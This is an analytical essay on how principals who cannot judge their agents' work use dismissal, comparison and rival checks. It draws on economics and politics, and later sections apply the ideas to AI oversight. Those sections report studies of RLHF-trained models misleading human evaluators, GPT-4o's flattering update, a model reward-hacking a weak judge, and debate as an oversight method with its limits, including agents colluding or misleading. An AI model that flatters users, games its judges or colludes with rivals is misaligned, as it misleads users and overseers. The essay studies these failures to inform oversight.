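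But a principal doesn't need to be nearly certain before acting. Suppose half of all managers are skilled and beat the market by 2% a year on average, while the other half only match it. Keeping those who beat the market by more than 1% a year over three years would sort managers correctly about 61% of the time. A manager who fails this test has a 39% chance of being skilled, compared with 50% for a new one, so replacing her is worth about 0.23% a year on average. The institution must pay to sell one manager's investments and buy another's, which may use up the whole gain.

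Goyal and Wahal's results fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that managers hardly differ in skill. In either case, institutions would gain little from choosing among them. Some managers were also dismissed for reasons other than poor returns. And the right to dismiss managers may still make all of them work harder, an effect the study could not detect by comparing dismissed managers with newly hired ones.

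These principals also choose for reasons other than results. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2020) studied hiring by institutions that handed over $1.6 trillion to investment firms between 2002 and 2017. It found that personal connections between a firm and the institution, or the institution's consultant, influenced who was hired. The published version (2024) finds that a connection increased a firm's chance of being hired about as much as good past performance did, but did not lead to higher returns afterwards.

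The 2020 version also reported that the firms that institutions chose later earned significantly less than the ones they turned down. The abstract of the 2024 version omits this result, so it is safer to conclude only that connections did not help. Replacing a manager with one connected to the consultant does little to punish poor results.

Kartik and colleagues also find that, when conditions favour strong incentives, voters may sometimes replace an incumbent whose record suggests that she is better than the average newcomer. Voters who looked only at results would keep her, but these voters expect that if she is an opportunist, she will relax now that she has a good reputation, while a new opportunist would still work to build one.

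### How bad a failure has to be

The number of years a principal needs falls quickly as the difference in performance grows. The same test, with the same 6% noise, gives these figures.

| Difference from the market each year | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 144 |
| 2% | 36 |
| 4% | 9 |
| 6% | 4 |
| 12% | 1 |

A client whose adviser trails the market by 12% a year will usually notice in time to do something about it. If the adviser instead spends 1% a year on unnecessary fees, she won't be able to tell from her returns, although she may lose a large part of her savings over a working life. She could find out quickly by reading the fee schedule, which has no noise in it, but then she would be judging what the adviser does rather than the results.

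A single event can be enough reason to remove an agent if it rarely happens under a good one. Suppose a railway has a fatal crash in 1% of years under a good director and in 10% of years under a bad one, and the owners think there is a 60% chance that theirs is good. After a crash, that chance falls to 13%. The owners can work this out without knowing anything about signalling.

A year without a crash raises the chance that the director is good only from 60% to 62%, and ten such years raise it to about 80%. A visible disaster is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent is bad than a quiet record is that an agent is good. A bad director has about a 35% chance of getting through ten years without a crash, and the owners would then trust her more than when they appointed her.

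The owners also learn less from a crash if someone else could have caused it. Suppose another company maintains the track, and its mistakes cause a crash in 10% of years whoever runs the trains. If the owners can't tell these crashes from ones their director causes, the chance that she is good falls only from 60% to 46% after a crash. They might reasonably keep her if the alternative looked no better.

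When results are delayed, they may reflect none of the current agent's decisions. If economic policies take five years to work and governments serve four-year terms, the economic results of a government's first term come from its predecessors' decisions. Voters who remove it because life got worse do so before they can see whether its own policies work, and if those policies succeed, the next government will get the credit.

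## How agents adapt to the way they are judged

In the simple models so far, a more accurate signal either helped the principal or made no difference. But those models assumed that an agent could produce a favorable signal only by behaving well. Agents who want to avoid being replaced also learn what the principal looks at, and put their effort there.

A principal who becomes a somewhat better judge may end up with worse service. Whether this happens depends on what the principal has learned to observe and how much the agent wants to keep the job.

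### Work the principal can measure and work the principal can't

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom study agents who divide their attention among several tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills that tests can measure. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

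Suppose a builder will happily work ten hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between care, which the owner can't measure, and speed, which she can. The weekly value of the job to her is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. Under a fixed wage, she can ask for five hours of each and get a value of 25. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, he spends all his time on speed, and the value falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this kind of case pays a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk to his income.

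The threat of dismissal can have the same effect as the bonus. Suppose keeping the job is worth 10 to the builder, but he takes some pride in careful work and would lose 3 by neglecting it. The owner keeps him if he seems to be on schedule, which happens with probability *q* if he spends all his time on speed and 1 − *q* if he divides it equally between speed and care. Neglecting care therefore raises his chance of staying by 2*q* − 1. When *q* is 0.6, the increase is worth 2 to him, so he stays careful. When *q* is 0.7, it is worth 4, so he neglects care. The value of the builder's work then falls from 25 to 0 because the owner has become better at judging speed.

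These are the same numbers as in the earlier incentive model, where an accuracy above 0.65 made the agent behave well. Here that accuracy makes him behave badly because the signal covers only half the job.

The example is extreme, since few jobs become worthless when the agent neglects one part. Some tasks also support each other, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding test results if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach children to think. Their builder also works willingly without a bonus, whereas a principal whose agent does nothing unless threatened has to keep threatening. In the 2011 repair experiment, about a quarter of sellers treated every customer correctly when nothing forced them to, so principals may face agents of either kind.

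Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies that don't require the employer to get better at evaluating work. An employer who can't measure the main work can restrict what else the employee does in working hours, so that less competes for the employee's attention. Or the employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A principal could similarly divide responsibilities and use dismissal mainly against the agent whose work is easy to measure.

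Some evidence suggests that firms consider how hard performance is to measure. In studies of the electronics industry that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, firms were most likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where they found it hard to measure each person's sales. The theory predicts this, because employees can have weaker incentives than independent sellers. The studies support the mechanism, but they concern pay and employment, so they don't show how large its effect is when the threat of removal is the only incentive.

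### Following public opinion in order to stay

The visible part of a politician's job is often whether a decision is popular. In a 2001 paper, Kenneth Shotts, a political economist at Stanford, and two colleagues defined pandering as carrying out a policy that voters think is best for them when the policymaker knows that another would be better. Snyder (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes Shotts's example of Earl Warren, the governor of California. In 1950, facing a difficult re-election, Warren proposed that all state employees swear they were not Communists. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for university staff, and his later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

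Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), show how the right to remove an official can do harm by encouraging pandering. An official makes one decision in each of two terms and knows which of two policies is better for the public. Voters know only that the popular policy is more likely to be the better one. Suppose that probability is 60%, that 80% of officials want what is best for the public while the others want the opposite, and that voters don't learn before the election whether the first decision was right.

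An official nobody can remove, such as a judge appointed for both terms, follows her own preference. She is right 80% of the time, so the public can expect 1.6 good decisions out of two. If voters made both decisions by referendum, they could expect 1.2.

Now suppose voters can remove the official, and she cares more about staying in office than about the first decision. She chooses the popular policy whatever she knows, and is right 60% of the time. The voters learn nothing about her preferences and re-elect her. She faces no election in her second term, so she follows her own preference and is right 80% of the time. She makes an average of 1.4 right decisions over the two terms, and the voters would have done better without the right to remove her.

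Part of the harm comes from officials who share the public's interests and know that the unpopular policy is better, but choose the popular one anyway.

An official who cares more about the decision than about staying in office doesn't pander. Voters then replace anyone who chose the unpopular policy, since such officials are somewhat less likely to share the public's interests. Voters can expect about 1.63 good decisions, slightly more than with the judge. With the same voters and the same information, the right to remove therefore adds about 0.03 expected good decisions when officials care little about office and subtracts 0.2 when they care a lot.

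This complicates the earlier incentive model's remedy for a weak signal, which was to make the position more valuable. The remedy works if behaving well is the only way agents can improve their chances of keeping the position. If they can also improve their chances by following opinion, a more valuable position can make them behave worse.

Maskin and Tirole also find that politicians, because they want to stay in office, have less reason than judges to pay for research into which policy is best and more reason to pay for opinion polls. They therefore recommend leaving highly technical decisions to officials who don't face re-election. They expect less pandering on momentous decisions such as going to war, where officials care more about their legacy.

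Voters can discourage pandering if they may learn before the election whether an official's decision was right. Snyder describes a model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth in which voters keep an official who made a popular choice unless someone proves it wrong, but keep one who made an unpopular choice only if someone proves it right. Suppose staying in office is worth 2 to an official, making the right decision is worth 1, and voters learn the truth before the election with probability *q*. If she knows that the unpopular policy is right, choosing it gives her 1 + 2*q*, while following opinion gives her 2(1 − *q*). She does the right thing if *q* is at least 0.25, so voters don't need to be sure of learning the truth.

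News media can raise this probability, and Ashworth and Shotts find that good media usually reduce pandering. But even unbiased journalists make mistakes, and a politician who fears they will wrongly condemn an unpopular decision may choose the popular one instead. Journalists who criticise only when the evidence of error is overwhelming can sometimes make it easier for her to do the right thing.

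Shotts and Brandice Canes-Wrone looked for signs of pandering in 235 American presidential budget proposals between 1972 and 1999. Presidents responded most to public opinion when re-election was near. According to Newswise, those whose approval ratings were well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. This fits the theory, because a president who is nearly certain to win or lose gains little by following public opinion. But it doesn't prove pandering, since the public may have been right about the budget.

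### When voters can see the policy itself

Learning more about an official's actions, rather than their results, can help or hurt a voter. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) models policies as points on a line, with the voter's favourite at 0. A moderate politician always chooses 0. An extremist in the incumbent's party prefers a point to the right, and one in the challenger's party prefers a point equally far to the left. The voter and the extremists each lose the square of the distance between the policy and their own favourite. The winner of the election governs for a second and final term and chooses the policy she prefers.

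Suppose the extremists' favourites are at 0.8 and −0.8, and half of all politicians are moderates. If the voter sees the policy, any choice other than 0 reveals the incumbent as an extremist, and he removes her. She therefore has two sensible options. She can imitate a moderate completely, which costs her 0.64 this term, or choose 0.8 and give up on re-election. If she gives up, her successor is equally likely to be a moderate, whose policy costs her 0.64, or an opposing extremist, whose policy costs her 2.56. The average is 1.6. If the second term counts for a share *d* of the total, she gives up when

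1.6*d* ≤ 0.64(1 − *d*),

which means when *d* is at most about 0.29. In general, the cutoff is 1 / (5 − 3*p*), where *p* is the probability that a politician is a moderate.

If the voter can't see the policy, he knows only how well off he is, which also depends on luck. The extremist can then improve her chances a little by moderating a little, so she chooses a policy in between. When the second term counts for 25%, she chooses about 0.66, and the voter removes extremists 59% of the time and moderates 41% of the time. When it counts for 50%, she chooses about 0.49, and the voter removes extremists 55% of the time and moderates 45% of the time.

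The table shows the voter's expected loss over both terms, so lower numbers are better. The first row adds the case of a voter who sees nothing, so an extremist can safely ignore them.

| What the voter sees | Second term counts for 25% | Second term counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Only how well off he is | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| How well off he is and the policy | 0.28 | 0.16 |

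In both columns, the voter does better with some information than with none. But when the second term counts for 25%, he is worse off seeing the policy than knowing only how he is doing. Seeing the policy lets him identify every extremist, but extremists respond by no longer acting like moderates. When the second term counts for 50%, extremists imitate moderates completely, and the voter gains from seeing the policy.

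That gain has a drawback, because a voter who sees the same policy from everyone can't tell whom to keep. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita show that if the second term matters enough, the voter can be better off uninformed in this case too, because he learns more about whom he is electing when imitation is less complete.

They find a similar effect when politicians choose how hard to work and nobody, including the politicians, knows how able they are. A voter who can't see effort may mistake the results of hard work for ability, which gives politicians a reason to work hard. A voter who can see effort takes it into account when judging ability. Seeing effort leaves the voter worse off unless extra effort helps weak politicians more than strong ones.

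Some irrationality can also help. As Fearon's result implies, a rational voter can't commit to the rule that would give incumbents the best incentives. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita find that in almost every case, some departure from rational voting would leave the voter better off. For example, a voter who is slightly too lenient can get more moderate policy from an extremist than a voter who weighs the evidence correctly, because a small move towards the centre then improves the extremist's chances of re-election by more. But other departures do harm, and there is no particular reason to expect voters to make the helpful mistakes rather than the harmful ones.

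Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that evidence about voters' competence cannot settle how well democracy performs, because politicians respond to the voters they face. This includes reassuring evidence, such as experiments in which people judge a worker's record sensibly. They do not claim that democracy would work better or worse if voters knew less or reasoned worse.

The uninformed voter in the model still knows how well off he is, so the model gives no reason to deny a saver with a twenty-year retirement plan the only information she could get.

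### When hard work hides ability

The same problem arises with results in the 2017 model, where harder work made strong and weak politicians difficult to tell apart. Ashworth and colleagues give examples of when to expect this. A politician designing an ambitious reform achieves more with extra effort when she has good relations with the civil service, because officials will work hard on it with her. Stronger incentives then make good politicians stand out. If her job is instead to monitor the civil service, extra effort matters more when relations are bad, because she can't rely on goodwill, so stronger incentives make the results of good and bad politicians more alike.

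The same job can change from one case to the other as effort rises. At low levels of effort, a politician who is an expert on a bill can use extra hours to improve its details, while a novice is still learning the basics. Once both are working very hard, the expert has only finishing touches left, and the novice starts to catch up.

This also makes it hard to judge a principal from outside. Ashworth and colleagues show that voters may sensibly demand less when politicians are working harder, because they can then learn less about ability from the results. A lenient electorate may therefore be getting more effort than a strict one.

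### Training AI systems on human approval

Politicians have to guess what voters will reward, whereas developers often train AI systems on people's ratings, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. This training strengthens whatever behavior earned approval, even if the model has no wish to avoid being replaced.

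In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model better or only more convincing. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

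The table shows results from two versions of the story task, which used different models to predict ratings, and from the programming task. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
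| Stories, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. In the second version of the story task, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

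The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the programs often passed. Training had rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. These simple tests played the same role as the schedule in the builder's case.

Later work weakened these findings considerably. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026) reports that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted ratings did not receive the stories. With no way to find the right answer and no reward for finding it, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

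The critics then reran the version with general ratings, using complete stories, a newer model and some other changes. Training on predicted approval now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, the model learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its predicted approval rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

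So the original experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training on approval makes models misleading. But people did approve more wrong answers from the models it produced, because a judge who had never seen the story could reward only how good an argument sounded. This is relevant to any principal who can't evaluate an agent. The rerun suggests that training on approval can produce better answers when the judge has enough information to recognise them. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the judge's extra information, because the model answering the questions also got the full stories.

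### Satisfaction as a reason to keep an agent

The critics accept that training on feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

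OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, it gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and released the update.

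OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had used users' approval both as a reward in training the model and as a test of the result. A model that had learned to please users would also please the users who tested it, so the two signals were likely to be wrong in the same cases, which would defeat the purpose of combining them. The expert testers' unease deserved more weight than such a small group would usually get, because OpenAI hadn't trained the model to win their approval.

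The figures from the 2024 experiment show how much less informative approval can become this way. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and people approve 80% of the right ones. If they also approve 46.7% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 63% chance of being right. If training raises the approval rate for wrong answers to 70.2%, that chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% for all answers.

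GPT-4o's later history is harder to interpret. OpenAI replaced it with a newer model in the summer of 2025, restored it for paying customers after many users demanded it back, and later retired it. The users had no formal power over which models OpenAI offered, but for a time their protest worked like a vote to keep an agent.

Their attachment doesn't show that they had judged badly. OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering update, and people may have preferred the older model's tone or got used to working with it. If someone wants a pleasant conversation, their enjoyment is good evidence that the model provides one, and nobody else is in a better position to judge.

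Satisfaction is much weaker evidence of the quality of advice, as ASIC's study of retirement plans showed. After the withdrawal, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. Someone might use the same model for companionship and for advice on whether to stop taking a medicine. They can judge the companionship well but not the medical advice, and they have to keep or replace the model as a whole.

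## Whether competing agents help a principal who cannot judge any one of them

Someone who can't tell whether an AI model's medical advice is sound can ask another company's model the same question. If the two answers contradict each other, she knows that at least one is wrong, which she couldn't have learned from either alone.

Competition might make up for a principal's poor judgment in three ways. The principal can compare an agent's results with those of rivals doing the same job. A rival who wants the job has a reason to look for the incumbent's faults, and usually knows the work well enough to find them. And a principal who decides to leave an agent has others to hire. None of this seems to require the principal to understand the work.

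### Comparing agents who face the same luck

Suppose an agent's result is the sum of her quality, luck that affects everyone in her line of work, and luck that affects only her. The standard deviations are 1 for quality, 3 for shared luck and 1 for private luck. The variance of the result is then 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, and quality accounts for about 9% of it. A principal who called an agent good whenever her result was above average would be right about 60% of the time.

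A principal can compare two agents' results without learning anything about the work. Subtracting one result from the other removes the luck the agents share. The differences in quality and in private luck each have a variance of 2, so quality now accounts for 50% of the variance in the difference between results. The agent with the better result is the better agent 75% of the time. That accuracy was enough to make an agent behave well in the earlier incentive model, where 60% was too low.

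A principal who cannot judge an agent alone may be able to judge it by comparing it with others doing the same job, which economists call yardstick competition. *Incumbent Behavior* (Besley and Case, 1992) applied the idea to taxes. Politicians know what public services cost, but voters don't. Good politicians charge the true cost, while bad ones charge more and waste or keep the difference. Suppose bad governors add 10 and costs are the same in two neighbouring states. If one governor charges 120 and the other 110, the true cost must be 110, so voters know that the first governor is bad. If both charge 120, voters can't tell whether the services really cost 120 or whether they cost 110 and both governors are bad.

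Voters who compare governors can therefore spot a bad one only if her neighbour is good. If half of all politicians are bad, comparison halves the chance that voters re-elect a bad one. If 90% are bad, it reduces that chance by only a tenth, so it helps least when bad politicians are common and voters need the help most. Comparison also ranks agents without showing whether any of them is good enough. Good retirement advice was so rare in ASIC's study that even the better of two advisers would usually not have given it.

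In Besley and Case's model, bad governors can also restrain themselves to win re-election. When a neighbouring state has low taxes, voters tolerate less tax at home, and some bad governors take less to keep up. Others, whose costs are high, decide that re-election isn't worth the sacrifice and take as much as they can. First-term taxes can therefore rise in some states, even though voters can more easily see whom to remove.

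Besley and Case found that American governors from 1960 to 1989 were more likely to lose office after raising taxes, but less likely to if neighbouring states had raised theirs too. They counted most governors who retired voluntarily as defeated, assuming they had expected to lose. The simple correlations were weak, at about 0.15 for a state's own tax changes and −0.10 for its neighbours'. The data didn't measure the quality of services, so a governor who raised taxes to improve schools looked the same as one who wasted the money.

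States' tax changes tended to follow their neighbours', and Besley and Case (1995) call their results encouraging for the idea that politicians set taxes with votes in mind. But states might also copy each other to avoid losing residents and businesses. Research on British local elections between 1979 and 1990 found no sign that voters compared their taxes with those in neighbouring areas. There is some evidence that voters in national elections compare their country's economy with others, which would stop them from rewarding a government for a worldwide boom.

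Comparing agents removes only the effect of luck they share. Pension funds already compare their investment managers with the market, but each manager's own luck still makes it very hard to tell which ones are skilled.

### Paying a rival to check the work

A second opinion doesn't depend on results, because the rival examines the work itself. Suppose a quarter of dentists would recommend unnecessary treatment, roughly as in the Swiss study. If their mistakes were unrelated, two dentists would both recommend it only about 6% of the time. A patient who accepted treatment only when both agreed would avoid most of the unnecessary work, though she would also miss treatment she needed whenever one dentist overlooked a problem. If the same harmless mark on a tooth misled every dentist, a second opinion wouldn't protect her.

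When two experts disagree, the principal has to decide between them. The Australians who watched videos of rival advisers had to do this, and hearing both sides seemed to help them most on subjects they already partly understood.

Second opinions can also cost more than they are worth. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues consider a buyer who pays a company for AI-written code and can't see whether the company used an expensive model or a cheap one. Checking that the code compiles costs almost nothing but reveals little. Hiring a programmer to inspect it reveals more. Suppose good code is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the company 1 to produce, and an inspection costs 1. Without an inspection, the company will use the cheap model. With one, the buyer pays 1 for the code and 1 for the inspection, and so gains nothing.

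The right to replace an agent makes second opinions cheaper, because the principal doesn't have to check everything. Suppose again that an agent values the position at 10 and loses 3 by behaving well. If the principal gets a perfectly accurate second opinion on a random 30% of agents' work and dismisses anyone it catches, a neglectful agent loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, which is just enough to deter neglect. In Garbuz and colleagues' model, a buyer can similarly save money by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment when an inspection goes well. In theory she can always save a little more this way, so no contract is the best one, but a real supplier would probably stop believing her promises if they became too large.

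The principal must also decide what the checker stands to gain. A rival who could take over the job has a reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them or make them up. A checker who can't take over has less reason to search hard or to mislead the principal, and is closer to a neutral tester than a competitor.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using competition between two AI systems to help a person answer a question they couldn't answer alone. The systems argue for opposing answers, and the person decides which is right. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

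Chess shows how this could work. A beginner can't tell which side is winning in a complicated position, but if two experts disagree about it, they can play the game out, and the beginner only has to recognise checkmate. She follows one line of play out of an enormous number and trusts each expert to choose the moves that would expose the other's mistakes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the 2018 paper's proof that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge who can do only fairly quick checks can correctly answer any problem in the class PSPACE. Computers can solve these problems with limited memory but may need an astronomically long time.

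Real debaters and judges are less reliable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that in early experiments, short debates about a text did not help judges answer questions about it. Debate worked better in later experiments where only the debaters could see the text, but some of that benefit probably came from the debaters quoting it.

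In one experiment, the judges had no expertise in the subject. Each judge chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges heard from a single copy of the model, which researchers had assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement. Their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

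Having a rival helped, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups of judges who voted after the debate were right 65.3% of the time when confident judges' votes counted for more. Individual judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so a principal might do best to act on a debate only when it leaves her fairly confident.

When the judges were AI models, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

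*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The table compares this with a version that had no critic. The judge's score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and the last column shows how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had worked through the solution for itself.

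| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score | Judge checked, without and with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

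The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. The last two changes were not statistically significant. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often only summarised the critic's view. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of the critic's ability from the effect of the judge's checking.

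Where debate worked, a single criticism produced nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts. On the programming problems, a second model that only argued for its own solution did not help. This suggests a rival helps the principal more by examining the incumbent's work than by offering an alternative the principal can't judge either.

Agents can also learn how to persuade a particular judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether its answers were right. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable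 for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting its objections to 150 words. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless someone restrains them, so a principal who relies on debate needs to know something about her own weaknesses as a judge.

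### When every alternative has the same fault

Knowing an agent's faults helps little if every possible replacement shares them. In the earlier model of good and bad agents, the right to replace one agent raised expected quality by 0.25 when the signal was perfect. Suppose there is a 60% chance that all agents are the same type as the first. A principal who dismisses a bad agent then gets a good one only 20% of the time instead of 50%, and the right adds only 0.1.

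AI systems from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, and also when both were accurate, even if different companies had built them. Switching between the best models may therefore change less than a user expects.

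Unrelated models can make the same errors because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this and still found more shared errors among 38 models than chance would produce. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by testing how well software could compress their answers together. The excess of shared errors was about half as large among the least similar pairs as among the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict this excess.

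Several models that make related mistakes are worth fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. If the errors of *N* models have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same small model and 0.40 between different small models. Ten runs of one model are then worth about 1.4 independent opinions, and ten different models about 2.2. At a correlation of 0.40, no number of models is worth more than 2.5. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the models err together more than usual. Training on people's preferences was one cause, and raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model.

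*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This probably overstates how much their mistakes have in common. If two forecasters both reasonably give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, they have identical errors, although neither reasoned badly. The combined forecasts of people on the site Metaculus were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, so a different kind of competitor may help the principal more than another model would. But the people on Metaculus had the advantage of being able to follow the news.

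*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows what a principal loses by being unable to judge. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote was right on only 84.3% of questions. The best single model got 90.5%. A principal who could recognise a correct answer would have gained a lot from consulting all 15 models. If she could only count votes, she would have done better to rely on the best model, provided she knew which it was.

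Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports cases where GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confidently wrong in the same way, though it used only 46 questions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about people who apply to several banks or employers. If their models share a blind spot, applying to several may be little better than applying to one.

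### Choosing among ten AI systems

Even when the alternatives differ, the principal has to find a good one. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, asked 330 people to each make 30 decisions about skin-cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%.

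Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy rating, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. A final group saw enough information to identify every bad system. The table shows how often participants who used a system chose a bad one.

| Participants saw | 3 of 10 bad | 6 of 10 bad | 9 of 10 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 32.1% | 56.6% | 92.2% |
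| Accuracy rating | 5.5% | 34.6% | 84.5% |
| Full information | Not tested | Not tested | 7.7% |

Participants who saw only names did about as well as they would have by picking systems at random. The accuracy rating helped a lot when most systems were good. When nine out of ten were bad, three of the four highly rated systems were bad, so even someone who always picked from those four would have chosen a bad one 75% of the time.

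Participants with full information usually found the good system, but they still made about 42% of the decisions themselves and earned less as a result. People may not use the best agent even when they know which one it is.

The ten systems changed after every decision, so participants couldn't return to one that had worked well or avoid one that had worked badly. Erlei and colleagues therefore tested how people choose among unfamiliar systems, not how they replace one they have used for years.

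### Collusion, misleading rivals and the cost of switching

Agents may prefer not to compete. Suppose a principal gives a contract worth 10 each year to whichever of two agents did better work, and tosses a coin if they did equally well. Good work costs an agent 3. Each agent can expect 5 − 3 = 2 if both work well, but 5 if both neglect the work, and the principal sees only a tie when they do.

An agent who works well while the other neglects the work gets 10 − 3 = 7 that year. If the other responds by working well from then on, both get 2 a year afterwards. Mutual neglect is then stable if the agents value next year's payoff at least 0.4 times as much as this year's. With three agents, the threshold rises to 0.55, so neglect is harder to sustain. The agents don't need a secret agreement, as long as each can see what the others do.

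The debates in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had some protection against collusion. One side gained from the judge's decision only what the other lost, so the two could not raise their combined reward by going easy on each other. Neighbouring governments lack this protection, since both can raise taxes and still win re-election.

Rivals can also mislead the principal. Begin and colleagues had ten copies of a small model debate questions with two possible answers. One copy alone was right 70.2% of the time. Debate raised accuracy to 74.0% when nine copies were honest, but lowered it to 44.0%, worse than guessing, when nine were trying to mislead. Adding competitors therefore helps only if enough of them have a reason to be truthful.

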